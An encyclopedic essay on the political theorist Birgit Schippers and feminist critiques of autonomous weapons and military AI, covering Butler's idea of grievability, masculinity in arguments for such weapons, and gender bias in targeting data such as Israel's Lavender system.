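# Birgit Schippers and the feminist critique of military AI and autonomous weapons

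## Schippers's work on drones, autonomous weapons and feminist theory

Birgit Schippers is a political theorist and legal scholar at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. She writes about human rights, artificial intelligence and feminist thought, and some of her work concerns drones and autonomous weapons. Feminist scholars and campaigners have criticised these weapons and military AI in general, including software that only recommends targets to people. They argue that ideas about manhood increase demand for the technology, that the data behind it are gender-biased, and that any remedy must address both problems. Schippers has written about weapons and about gender, but largely in separate texts, which makes her own contribution to this critique harder to identify.

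An autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Bode and Huelss, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, contrast it with the drone, which a person flies and fires by remote control. According to *Targeting people* (2019), by the advocacy group Article 36, sensors collect data, software compares the data with a target profile that people encoded beforehand, and a match leads to force without anyone evaluating the data first. A decision-support system analyses data and suggests targets or actions, but a person formally decides. Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs are decision-support systems; E-International Relations' *Droned Lives, from Gaza to the World* describes them as software that helps the military establish "killable targets". Meaningful human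 control is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and authority over each use of force to be responsible for it. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. According to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), they still disagreed when they met there in March 2026, and a key question was whether existing humanitarian law suffices.

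### From feminist philosophy to technology law

Schippers studied political science in Berlin and completed her doctorate in politics at Queen's University Belfast in 2005. Her first book, *Julia Kristeva and Feminist Thought* (2011), is about the Bulgarian-French philosopher and psychoanalyst. Her second, *The Political Philosophy of Judith Butler* (2014), focuses on what Butler, an American philosopher best known for a theory of gender, wrote after 2001 about war, sovereignty and who counts as human. Its cases include the Western interventions in Iraq and Afghanistan and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The political theorist Samuel Chambers, who endorsed the book, thought Schippers might be the first author to take those later writings seriously on their own terms.

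She was by then a senior lecturer in politics at St Mary's University College Belfast, and she still held that post when she edited *The Routledge Handbook to Rethinking Ethics in International Relations* (2020), which contains her chapter on autonomous weapons. The year before, the college had given her £750 to attend a meeting in Geneva of the UN expert group on these weapons, where diplomats were debating the subject.

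She then moved into law, completing a master's degree at Queen's in 2022, according to the University of London's *Dr Birgit Schippers*, and now teaches internet law and technology regulation at Strathclyde. Most of her current research is on biometric technologies, such as facial and emotion recognition, and their effects on political rights. In her University of Strathclyde profile, she writes that this work builds on her earlier research on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons and the geopolitics of drones. She also describes feminist theory there as a "long-standing interest", but does not connect it to the weapons research. Her most direct treatment of gender and AI, the chapter "Just AI? Gender, power, and intersectional discrimination" (2025), appeared in a volume about work and organisations.

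### Butler on gender, vulnerability and grievable life

Butler argued early on, in *Gender Trouble* (1990), that behaviour produces gender rather than expressing a gender already inside the person. Social norms prescribe how men and women should move, speak, dress and desire. People repeat these patterns from childhood, mostly without choosing to, and the repetition creates the impression of an underlying natural identity. Butler calls this performativity. People who do not fit the norms may not be recognised as proper men or women or, in extreme cases, as proper people. But the norms can change, because they depend on repetition and people can repeat them badly or in a way that alters their meaning.

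In her *Book Review* of *Frames of War* (2009), then Butler's newest book, Schippers explains how Butler's theory of gender leads to a theory of war. Butler had argued earlier that a culture which forbids same-sex love also prevents people from mourning it, because they cannot acknowledge the loss of an attachment they cannot acknowledge having ("never-loved-never-lost"). *Frames of War* applies the same reasoning to people whom others never recognize as living a life, and whose deaths others therefore do not count as losses. This common root of the gender and war theories matters for connecting Schippers's two bodies of work.

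*Precarious Life* (2004), a set of essays Butler wrote after the attacks of September 11, came between those two arguments. It starts from the premise that skin and flesh expose a person to touch, care and violence, and that everyone depends for survival on people they did not choose. The attacks made that exposure plain to Americans. In Butler's view, their government responded by trying to restore an image of invulnerability. On this reading, New Left Review's *Injured Egos* describes the Iraq invasion as "a defensive reaction to that breach". Butler also asked why Americans were often able to mourn only their own countrymen, and traced this to global inequality and what Butler called a "differential allocation of grievability". Grievability means whether a life publicly counts as one whose loss would be mourned.

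*Frames of War* adds two tools, one of which is a distinction between precariousness, the vulnerability and dependence all humans share, and precarity, the extra vulnerability that social and political arrangements impose on some of them. Butler's ethics rests on precariousness, since shared dependence gives people a responsibility toward one another. Butler's political complaint is that states and economies distribute precarity unequally.

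The other tool is the frame, which Schippers explains as an interpretative structure that regulates which lives people recognise as lives, and so whose deaths they feel as a loss. Butler takes up the anthropologist Talal Asad's question of why a suicide bombing horrifies Western audiences more than state violence does, and answers that frames shape feeling before anyone begins to reason about it. The most developed example is the photographs that American guards took of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Schippers reports Butler's reading that the pictures set a Western, masculine, sovereign subject against a feminised version of the Muslim prisoner, and so deny the prisoner full humanity. Yet the frame does not determine how people respond. Viewers can feel outrage at someone who took a photograph to humiliate, and Butler relies on that capacity.

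Schippers admires Butler, but her review makes some serious criticisms. She finds that Butler never fully explains the concept of the frame and mentions its main reference points, Derrida and Goffman, only in a footnote. She also finds it unclear how frames relate to norms and under what social and historical conditions they arise. Pairing precariousness with precarity "produces something of a dilemma", because Butler does not say when, where or how a vulnerability inherent in existence becomes one that society imposes. Schippers also thinks Butler says too little about where feelings come from, given how much the book's argument relies on them. Butler rejects the psychoanalytic theory of the drives, and Schippers wonders whether engaging with it more closely would have helped.

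These objections are more relevant to weapons than she had occasion to note in a book review. A frame in a targeting system could lie in the training data, the category an engineer chose, the rules of engagement or the perception of the officer who approves a strike. Someone who wants to change the outcome needs to know where the frame lies, and a theory that leaves the link between frames and norms vague gives little help in finding it.

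### What she has written about weapons

Her clearest statement about autonomous weapons is a short article for a general audience, *Why technology puts human rights at risk* (2018), which first appeared in The Conversation and was republished by Phys.org. She begins with two familiar fears, that machine autonomy will lower the status of human beings and that nobody will be held responsible for the harm intelligent machines do. But she is "not sure" that rogue robots deserve the attention they get, and would rather people worried about the human use of AI in "unjust and unequal political, military, economic and social contexts".

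She calls this worry particularly pertinent to lethal autonomous weapons, and cites Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who feared that such systems would make life-and-death decisions with little or no human control. Her most specific military example is Project Maven, an American program that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. A group of scientists and Google employees opposed it until the company announced that it would not renew its contract. Maven analysed images for people to use, so it is closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon. Schippers includes it because AI links surveillance to killing, and then turns to the Snowden revelations and Cambridge Analytica. She mentions gender once, in a sentence on what critics call AI's "white guy problem", the tendency of systems that learn from existing data to reproduce racial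 and gender stereotypes. Her examples are policing, court decisions and employment, and she does not apply this point to weapons.

Scholars would cite Schippers's 2020 chapter, "Autonomous Weapons Systems and Ethics in International Relations", for her position. It is chapter 22 of the handbook, in the part on technology, directly after Thomas Gregory's chapter on drones and the ethics of war. In her *Introduction* (2020), Schippers presents the handbook as a departure from established paradigms, with room for a relational ethics that starts from encounter and "entanglement with the other". An obvious objection from such an ethics is that autonomous weapons remove the encounter. Her own chapter may make this objection, but that is only an inference, because the handbook's public description doesn't summarise individual chapters. The description also doesn't connect her chapter with gender,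 although the handbook includes a chapter on trans theorising by Laura Sjoberg.

Schippers also endorsed Bode and Huelss's book, praising its account of the challenges "generated by human-machine interaction and the weaponisation of artificial intelligence". An endorsement is weak evidence of her views, but the emphasis on interaction fits the 2018 article, in which machines matter because of what people do with them.

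Schippers opens "Drone Justice: Kill, Surveil, Govern" (2021) with the story of Mamana Bibi's family. On October 24, 2012, a drone strike killed Bibi and injured her grandchildren Zubair and Nabila while they were gathering okra in North Waziristan, in Pakistan's border region. A year later, her son Rafiq ur Rehman took the children to Washington to tell Congress about the strike. Five members came to hear them, and the family's lawyer had not been able to get a visa.

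Schippers uses the case to introduce the idea of a "scopic regime", an organised way of seeing that identifies the people below as terrorist targets "and thus as killable". She follows the geographer Derek Gregory, who warned against focusing on the drone as an object and asked scholars to study the wider "matrix of military violence" around it. Schippers extends that matrix from the battlefield to domestic life. Killing operates through the disposition matrix, the American database of terrorist suspects, while surveillance and governmentality (Michel Foucault's term for the steering of people's conduct) spread into life at home. Her examples include the management of populations during the COVID pandemic.

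The summary's argument is a fairly radical critique of militarised technology, but it is not presented as a feminist one. A feminist reading could make much of the victim being a grandmother, but gender plays no part in the summary's argument. The summary does not mention Butler either, although "killable" is close to "ungrievable" and readers who know the 2014 book will notice the similarity. Schippers does discuss masculinity and military violence together in the review of *Frames of War*, in the passage on Abu Ghraib, but the technology there is a camera.

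### Does grievability count against machines?

Schippers writes about killable people, but she does not apply Butler's later theory to them in the 2018 article, and the summary of "Drone Justice" contains no such argument either. She knows Butler's later work thoroughly, and the theory seems well suited to the subject. Still, the argument that follows is an inference from Butler and should be tested before anyone attributes it to either of them.

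The first part of the inference is plausible. If a frame regulates who registers as a living person, then a target profile is an unusually rigid frame. Engineers and officers write it before the attack, perhaps long before. The weapon then processes a person only as sensor data that match the profile or do not. Its software has no category for a life that someone would mourn, and nothing about the person can interrupt the attack unless the makers built in a way to stop it.

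This differs from Abu Ghraib in a way that Butler would care about, because the photographs had viewers who could revolt against what they were invited to feel. Schippers ends her review by praising Butler's wish, borrowed from Walter Benjamin, to "reach for the brake" and win time for reflection. With an autonomous weapon, no one can do that between the target match and the attack, and no one is left to feel sorry afterwards. *Moral Injury, Grief, and the Violence of War* (2024), a paper for a religious studies conference, connects Butler's idea of equal grievability with the testimony of American service members who suffered moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they came to see as wrong. Soldiers can grieve for people whose lives their own side had treated as not worth grieving, and some of them say so in public. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons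 removes that source of dissent.

But human beings did nearly all the killing that led Butler to this argument. People flew the drone that killed Mamana Bibi, and a US strike in Uruzgan province in Afghanistan killed civilians after people had judged them a threat. İşcen (2019), in *Forensic Aesthetics for Militarized Drone Strikes*, argues that operators misidentify targets partly because they have to piece together streams of information in real time and partly because they see through racialised ways of knowing. If that is right, putting a person back at the controls also brings back the racialised frame. Grievability is then an objection to the war, or to the way a state wages it, and gives no reason to prefer a soldier to a machine.

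A second difficulty is that Butler's concept of grievability describes whose deaths a society publicly marks, not how those people were killed. Whether a pilot or a machine kills someone, a whole nation may mourn the victim or no newspaper may print the victim's name. Five members of Congress came to hear Rafiq ur Rehman, and hardly more would have come if software had chosen the target.

A defender of the weapons could go further and argue that a profile is the better kind of frame because it is written down. Lawyers can inspect it and a ministry can correct it, which nobody can do with a tired operator's sense of who looks dangerous. This argument has some merit, but it depends on the people with access to the profile being willing to question it, and on Butler's account they share the same frames as everyone else. It also depends on people being able to read the profile, which may not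 be possible when a system has learned its categories from data.

After these objections, the argument from grievability is narrower than a case against machines as such, and I think more useful. It supports keeping people in the decision to the extent that they have a real chance to see past the frame, which requires time to look again, information from beyond the targeting software, and the authority to refuse. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions in seconds has none of these, so the argument applies to Lavender about as strongly as to a fully autonomous weapon. It hardly applies to a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because the system doesn't target people. This is consistent with the position of Article 36, which calls for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that do.

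Even the narrow version assumes that soldiers with time and information will sometimes be moved by the lives of people unfamiliar to them. How often that happens, and under what conditions, is an empirical question. Schippers found this part of the theory underdeveloped and asked Butler for a fuller account of where feelings come from.

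## How ideas of masculinity shape the case for autonomous weapons

Advocates of autonomous weapons present a machine without feelings as an improvement on human soldiers, who may hold fire out of sympathy for a target or commit a massacre out of fear or rage. The advocates worry more often about the massacre. Feminist critics think this preference for unfeeling machines owes much to militarised masculinity, the social link between being a man and being ready to fight, dominate or protect by force.

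They argue that military institutions treat reason, detachment and control as manly, and emotion as womanly. On this view, a weapon that feels neither fear nor pity looks like a better soldier because it has these manly qualities in a purer form than any man. Someone who argues for restraint or disarmament seems to lack them, so opponents can dismiss the proposal as soft without answering it.

### Cohn among the nuclear strategists

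Much of this reasoning goes back to *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn 1987), a study of the civilians who work out theories of nuclear deterrence. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn joined forty-seven other college teachers at a two-week workshop taught by these "defense intellectuals", who move between government, universities and think tanks. Nearly all of them were men. She then stayed for a year at the university's centre on defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. The paper describes what she heard and how learning to talk that way affected her.

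She liked many of these men, and wanted to know how decent people could calmly plan for mass death. She found her answer in their language, which she called "technostrategic". Analysts spoke of "countervalue attacks" when they meant burning cities. In one article she quotes, the author imagines a world where every missile carries a single warhead. Destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker uses up about two missiles for each one he destroys. The author concludes that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". That conclusion holds only if one counts missiles and ignores the people of the attacked country, where perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs would have fallen by then.

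The men used sexual imagery openly, though Cohn had expected to have to search for it. One lecturer said that "to disarm is to get rid of all your stuff". A professor described India's first nuclear explosion as "losing her virginity", and a military adviser to the National Security Council wrote of releasing most of America's megatonnage "in one orgasmic whump". The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had hoped their "baby" would be a boy, meaning not a dud. Cohn asked how any real man could consider disarmament if it is emasculation.

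As an experiment, she put her questions in plain English for a while, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed her questions were. When she switched to the jargon, they talked to her at length, but she could no longer say what she wanted to. The nearest term to peace was "strategic stability", a balance of weapons, and anyone who used the word "peace" came across as a "soft-headed activist". After some months she could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

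This is good evidence that a professional group prized detachment and made it hard to argue for restraint. It is weaker evidence that gender was the reason. Cohn was one observer at one centre, and she doesn't report a man trying the same experiment in plain English, so the analysts may have looked down on all outsiders, male or female. Women and doves also learned the jargon and enjoyed it. A feminist can easily accept this point, since it suggests that the masculine standard comes with the job and that hiring more women would not remove it.

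Cohn was more careful about inferring motives than some who cite her. She found the theory of "missile envy" too reductive, and warned that "individual motivations cannot necessarily be read directly from imagery". She was interested in how the imagery helped people feel at ease with their work.

### Protectors in Geneva

Cohn's study is about people planning to use bombs, although the strategists she studied called the guidance of some smart weapons "fire and forget". The closest equivalent for autonomous weapons is Santos de Carvalho's *A 'Male' Future?* (2018), which examines texts that participants in the CCW talks produced about a pre-emptive ban. She used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for the assumptions about power in their wording. She found that arguments against a ban gave the weapons stereotyped gender traits and cast the nation willing to use them as a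 "male-protector". Supporters of a ban criticised this only indirectly, and she urged them to confront it openly.

The ideal of the protector differs from that of the cool strategist. The protector is supposed to care about the people he defends and to prove it by being willing to use force. An autonomous weapon cannot care about anyone, but the ideal can still be used to justify it if the state is the protector and the weapon is only its instrument. On this view, a government that gives up the weapon fails in its duty to its people. This is a more respectable objection to a ban than calling the ban's supporters soft.

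Discourse analysis can show that such an image appears in the texts, but not that it persuaded any delegate or changed how any delegate voted. The study is also from early in the talks. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the expert group, in its 2017 and 2018 discussions, mentioned the importance of including gender perspectives, so the subject was only beginning to come up.

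Supporters of a ban soon became more direct. In October 2020 the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), backed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published Ray Acheson's paper "Autonomous weapons and patriarchy". Acheson (2020), in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*, presents the weapons both as technologies to prohibit and as products of wider structures that make violence more abstract and devalue human life. The complaint about abstraction is close to Cohn's. In a text for the University of Southern Denmark, Acheson calls both nuclear and autonomous weapons "gendered technologies of violence".

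In its statement for International Women's Day, which the Basque peace centre Gernika Gogoratuz carries in Spanish as *Un futuro feminista comienza ahora, con la prohibición de los robots asesinos*, the Campaign warns that the weapons could reinforce militarised masculinity. Evidence that the weapons would affect ideas of manhood in this way wouldn't establish that those ideas lead states to want the weapons, or vice versa.

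### Male bodies and female disguises

Heather Roff-Perkins, a scholar then at the University of Denver, found masculinity in the shape of humanoid robots being developed for the American military. She observed that SAFFiR, from the Navy, and Atlas, from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, were tall, broad-shouldered and V-shaped, with no compelling reason that she could see. She worried that making the ideal fighter look male would lead people to think that war is men's business and, since societies honour those who fight for them, that politics is too. A longer academic paper, *Gendering a Warbot*, predicts a division of labour in which masculine robots fight and feminine ones do research or humanitarian work.

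Roff-Perkins said she could not tell whether the designers had an ideal warrior in mind. Her examples also include a robot for putting out fires on ships. Her argument covers only a small part of the subject, because most of the systems that people call autonomous weapons, such as drones and loitering munitions, do not have a human shape.

In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Rebecca L. Jones studies female-presenting autonomous weapons in 42 or 43 live-action films (she gives both figures) released between 1927 and 2023. The films come from her larger survey of about 350 films with robots or AI, most of them American. She uses Butler's theory of gender as performance to interpret the characters and sorts them into three types. Lethal Seductresses use sexual allure to reach their targets, Threatening Machines pass unnoticed or look feminine only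 for decoration, and Uncontrolled Agents are under no one's control.

The oldest example is the machine-woman in *Metropolis* (1927), whose male controller sends her to incite workers and seduce rich men. In two 1960s comedies, a villain builds gynoids, robots in female form, to marry men for their money or kill them. Unlike the male robots in these films, who fight their way in, the female robots get in because nobody expects violence from a woman. In *Angel of H.E.A.T.* (1983), a gynoid falls in love with a woman she was sent to deceive and destroys her creator's robot army. Jones reads this partly as a warning that emotion might compromise a weapon built as a woman. Over time, though not steadily, the female robots change from seductresses under male control to agents with their own purposes. In *Space Sweepers* (2021), a former military robot with a man's voice decides for herself to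 live as a woman.

These plots don't match the prediction that feminine robots would get the gentle work, but they rely on the same belief that fighting is for men, because a female body works as a disguise only while people hold that belief. The study is evidence of what filmmakers expected audiences to recognise, but it is weak evidence of what a defence ministry wants to buy.

### Would machines make war less cruel to women?

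The best argument for autonomous weapons is that soldiers, most of them men, do terrible things to women in war, and machines would not. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, several advocates argued that "unlike human soldiers, they would never commit rape", as the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported from Geneva on the blog Duck of Minerva. She traced this claim to a broader argument, made most prominently by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that a machine "would never get tired, or go berserk when its buddy died". Sandvik and Lohne (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe debating a law professor who promised "a war without rape". All three quotations come from critics describing their opponents' arguments, and the opponents might have put them less bluntly.

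The argument is awkward for feminist critics because if militarised masculinity makes soldiers dangerous to women, replacing the soldiers should reduce that danger. It also shows that advocates admire only some of the traits considered manly. They want control without aggression, which a machine seems to offer.

Carpenter replied that the advocates wrongly pictured wartime rape as the work of undisciplined men acting on impulse, whereas states have often ordered it. Her examples include Japan's enslavement of Korean women in the Second World War, mass rape by the West Pakistani army during Bangladesh's secession, and Bosnia, where commanders threatened soldiers with castration and death if they refused. The definition of rape in international criminal law also covers penetration with an object, so a machine could carry out such an order, and it would not refuse. Carpenter quoted Human Rights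 Watch's warning that autonomous weapons could be "perfect tools for leaders who seek to oppress their own people", because such leaders would no longer need to fear their troops turning on them. The Campaign repeats the point about orders in its Women's Day statement.

Carpenter's reply refutes the claim that robots would end wartime rape, but some of its evidence is weak. Carpenter cites the political scientist Dara Cohen's data on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009, 67 of which had reports of rape by state forces. These reports don't establish that anyone ordered the rapes, and opportunistic rapes might become less common if there were fewer soldiers. One reader objected under Carpenter's post that no government would pay for a robot built to rape and face the resulting outrage when human soldiers already commit rape. The Bosnian case is also poor evidence for the value of human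 refusal, because the threats there were meant to make refusal nearly impossible.

Autonomous weapons don't guard prisoners, search houses or occupy towns, which are the situations in which soldiers have power over women at close quarters. In 85 per cent of the 67 wars, the reports included rape in detention. A state that bought the weapons would still need guards, so the promised benefit to women would probably be small even if every machine worked perfectly.

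Sandvik and Lohne criticize how the argument is used. In their later version for openDemocracy, they write that the struggle against rape has acquired "a kind of moral currency", which lobbyists and manufacturers now use to open new markets. They compare the argument with the promise of surgical precision in drone warfare, which also assumes that the technology will always work as intended. That comparison is useful, but the point about lobbyists doesn't refute the argument, which can be sound even when the person making it has something to sell.

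The critics' expectations of human beings pose a harder problem. The Campaign objects that killer robots would lack empathy and conscience. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges all objections of this kind, which he finds central to nearly every critique of the weapons. Feminist critics are especially vulnerable to his challenge because they also hold that military culture teaches soldiers to suppress empathy. They can answer that even rare refusals matter. A commander who knows that some soldiers may disobey, or talk afterwards, has a reason for caution that obedient machines would remove. But this answer defends human soldiers as an occasional obstacle to atrocity, which is a much more modest role than that of compassionate decision-makers.

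### From imagery to procurement

None of this research shows that ideas about masculinity cause states to buy or use autonomous weapons. Cohn ended her year still asking which people and institutions were responsible for new nuclear weapons, and what part the strategists' reasoning played in their decisions. To answer the same questions about autonomous weapons, researchers would have to study procurement files, interview the officials who sign the contracts, or compare states that face similar threats but differ in their ideas about gender.

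Ordinary military reasons could explain much of the demand for autonomous weapons, because even a government with no interest in manliness would have them. Jones lists the usual ones: the weapons let fewer soldiers do the same job, reach places that soldiers can't, and keep soldiers out of danger.

Drones raise a further difficulty because flying one removes the personal danger by which warriors traditionally proved themselves. For *Grim reapers*, Clark (2018) interviewed former British Reaper crews and found that their experience of lethal operations unsettles the usual division between masculine and feminine. Bayard de Volo (2016) reports in *Unmanned?* that the US Air Force was by then training more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined. Masculinity should have slowed this change if it means courage under fire, but helped it if it means technical control. Because the theory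 can explain either outcome, it needs to specify in advance which kind of masculinity matters in a given ministry.

Ideas of masculinity more plausibly affect which arguments people can make without losing credibility. Cohn saw this happen at her centre, and a researcher could test for it in Geneva by recording how delegates respond when different people make the same proposal in different words. This effect could influence policy even if no official ever bought a weapon to feel more masculine.

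Schippers does not appear to have taken a position on any of this. No known text of hers discusses masculinity and war technology, and the closest is her summary of Butler on the Abu Ghraib photographs.

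## Gender bias in military data and targeting

Targeting software can find people only by some description of them, and feminist critics argue that gender is part of that description even when nobody enters it. Gender bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats people because of their gender or a proxy for it. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for UNIDIR, Chandler (2021) argues that this bias can enter at any stage from data collection to the use of the finished system.

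### From data to attack

Machine learning finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples, so it depends on what someone has recorded. When Chandler wrote, about 40 per cent of the world's population had no internet access, and most of those people were women and girls, so data taken from the internet underrepresented them. In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, acknowledged similar gaps, saying that the data behind current systems did not represent the world's terrain "or even things like faces".

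People then label the examples. Pieceworkers sorted the more than 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a public database, into over 20,000 categories. Tools trained on it labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, and a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art. Anyone can see that mistake by looking at the pictures, but "combatant" is harder to check, because in a war without uniforms the label often reflects only an officer's decision at the time. In Afghanistan, forces decided who was an acceptable target partly by gender and age. Chandler expects that software trained on records of that war would learn a general rule that men of military age are potential targets and women and children are non-combatants.

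She contrasts this with an exercise in which cadets trained small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to attack red balloons and spare the other colours. Colour already marked the targets, so the exercise left out the task that soldiers in such a war find hardest, which is identifying whom to attack.

Removing gender from the data doesn't eliminate gender bias, because clothing or signs of a weapon can stand in for gender. These associations are also unreliable across regions, since a head covering typical of men in one region may mean something else in another.

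The operator sees only a name, a score or a marked figure on a screen, and none of this history. People under time pressure tend to defer to a machine even when other information contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, is a central concern of Provan (2025) in *Militarising Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy in Berlin. After the attack, someone records who died, and that record can become training data for the next system.

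Most of this account extrapolates from civilian technology, as Chandler acknowledges. In a factsheet for UNIDIR, Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho write that 44 per cent of 133 AI systems in a 2021 review showed gender bias. This popular figure measures how often known bias involved gender, not how common gender bias is among AI systems in general, because Chandler's description of the review makes clear that all 133 systems were already known to be biased in some way.

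### Missing women and suspecting men

Mohan and Cho warn that a weapon could mistake women for objects or civilian men for combatants. These errors have different causes and do different kinds of harm.

The concern about women comes largely from early tests of facial analysis software. In 2017 researchers tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men but for up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. A later evaluation, which Chandler also cites, found lower error rates, though they still tended to be higher for darker-skinned women. These results are old and are weak evidence of how accurate current software is, and weaker still for military sensors. But the danger is real, because a weapon designed to hold fire when it detects a civilian will not do so for a woman it has classified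 as an object, and an estimate of civilian deaths that misses women will be too low.

For men, the danger is that the software correctly recognises them as men but wrongly classifies them as fighters. An invented example shows how this can happen without any technical fault. Suppose that 10,000 adults live in an area, half of them men, and that 95 of the men and 5 of the women are fighters. Surveillance detects a behaviour, such as a pattern of phone use, in 80 per cent of fighters and 4 per cent of civilians of either sex. The software can flag everyone who shows this behaviour, or only the men who do. The last row of the table shows what would happen if it ignored the behaviour and flagged every man.

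| Rule | Fighters | Civilian men | Civilian women | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign alone | 80 | 196 | 200 | 17% |
| Sign and male | 76 | 196 | 0 | 28% |
| Male alone | 95 | 4,905 | 0 | 2% |

Adding "male" to the sign makes the list more accurate and cuts the number of civilians on it from 396 to 196. This is progress for civilian women, who are no longer listed, but the same civilian men remain on the list and are now the only people on it by mistake.

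Civilian men may even be worse off. A commander who refuses to act on any list that is less than a quarter correct would reject the list based on the sign alone but act on the one limited to men. Adding sex as a criterion would then expose 196 civilian men to attack, although it added no information about what any of them had done.

The filter also drops four of the women fighters whom the sign had flagged. An armed group that noticed this could send more women, and Chandler suggests that soldiers might use gender as camouflage against AI. The filter does not fully protect civilian women either, because it relies on software to tell the sexes apart. If that software mistook one in ten women for men, about 20 of the 200 civilian women would be back on the list.

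### Counting the dead as fighters

The best-known real case concerns American drone strikes under President Obama. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the government counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This wording describes how officials counted people already killed, although Provan presents it as a rule for choosing targets. A government could count this way and still choose its targets by other criteria.

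The counting rule also hides the errors. If an air force struck all 272 men on the filtered list in the invented example and applied the rule, it would record 272 dead fighters and no mistakes, although only 28 per cent of the men were fighters. Engineers who used those records to test the software would conclude that it was never wrong, and engineers who used them to train a new version would teach it that all the men had been fighters. In a real strike zone, the share of fighters among the men may be much higher than in the example, but no one could work it out from such records.

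Feminist groups call such a policy gender-based violence, a term many people reserve for violence against women. The term fits literally, since the state treats a man as a fighter partly because he is a man. A civilian recorded as a dead fighter is also no longer counted among those whose deaths the public might mourn, so bureaucratic records can affect what Butler calls grievability.

### The male check in Gaza

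Israel's war in Gaza provides the most direct evidence that gender has served as a test in AI-assisted targeting. The Israeli military's Lavender program gives each person a numerical rating for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Israeli soldiers described its use to the news outlets +972 and Local Call, whose reporting Provan summarises. They said that early in the war, officers had "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The soldiers spent about 20 seconds on each target and had to check only that the person was male. They knew that at least a tenth of the system's suggestions were wrong.

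Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the wrongly chosen person is a woman. If the system has confused a fighter with his cousin or with a man who shares his phone, the target passes the check. The invented example used the same male filter, but here a human applies it. The case therefore challenges the expectation that a person in the loop will correct a machine's bias, because the person was required only to check the target's gender.

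The test did not keep women safe either. Another system, Where's Daddy?, tracked men on the list and alerted the military when they reached a particular place, usually the family home. According to the same reporting, officers could accept up to 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant and up to 100 for a senior commander. A strike on a wrongly listed man could therefore also kill his wife, children and neighbours, whom no system had flagged.

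Israel has replied that such systems make targeting more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. Even if they do improve accuracy, the feminist criticism still applies, because the male filter in the example also improves accuracy. Civilian casualties also depend on the number of strikes. A former chief of staff said that during the eleven-day war of 2021 the military's AI produced 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously found at most 50 a year. At that rate the war would have yielded about 1,100 targets, so the number of wrong targets would have risen unless the error rate fell to less than a twentieth of its old level.

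The soldiers' accounts cover the early part of the war, and they cannot show how many of the people wrongly attacked were men. By March 2026 armed forces had also used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Iran and the Gulf, but there seems to be no comparable testimony about a gender test from those conflicts.

### What Schippers's work on discrimination adds

Schippers has written about biased AI mainly in connection with policing and work. Schippers (2019) argues in *Facial recognition* that programs trained on racially biased data misidentify people of colour, "especially women of colour", which could lead to unlawful arrests. In *Facial recognition technology*, an interview with eolas, she attributes the gender and racial bias to training images that are mostly of white, Asian and male faces. She also warns of automation bias and insists that trained operators "exercise meaningful control"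 and decide according to law. Campaigners demand something similar for weapons, although she is discussing public agencies and companies.

Schippers's chapter "Just AI?", in the volume on work edited by Bratton and Steele, concerns intersectional discrimination. Intersectionality is the view that gender, race, class and other divisions combine to produce harms that none explains alone. Applying this view to targeting is a useful inference from her subject, not her own claim. The category "military-age male" combines gender with age, and in practice with place and ethnicity too. Drone operators did not presume that young men in London or elderly women in Waziristan were fighters. Comparing only men with women, or only Pakistanis with Americans, would miss the group that was under suspicion.

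Schippers's point about automation bias applies to targeting almost unchanged, but her explanation of gender bias applies less well. A shortage of women's faces in the training data can explain why software fails to recognise a woman, but not why an army suspects a man it has identified correctly. A rejected job applicant can complain, and a court can order the employer to reconsider, but a person on a target list does not know about it and has no appeal. Their protection has to come beforehand, from the rule in humanitarian law that an attacker who is in doubt must presume a person to be a civilian. Presuming that someone is a combatant because of their sex and age reverses that rule.

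### Would better data fix it?

Engineers can reasonably answer much of this by collecting better data and testing the results for each group, and Chandler recommends both. She discusses proposals for datasheets, which record where a data set came from and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which report how well a system works for different groups of people. When researchers made a model card for software that detects smiles, they found that it too often detected smiles on older men who weren't smiling, and they suggested further training on pictures of older men.

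That repair works because anyone can see from a photograph whether a man is smiling, whereas nobody can tell from one whether he is a fighter. More pictures of women would help software recognise women, but more records of past strikes would only repeat the judgments of whoever labelled the dead. Chandler also distinguishes gender bias from statistical bias, which is a mismatch between a sample and its population. A sample can match the population exactly and still reproduce its inequalities. In the invented example, the figures are correct and most fighters really are men.

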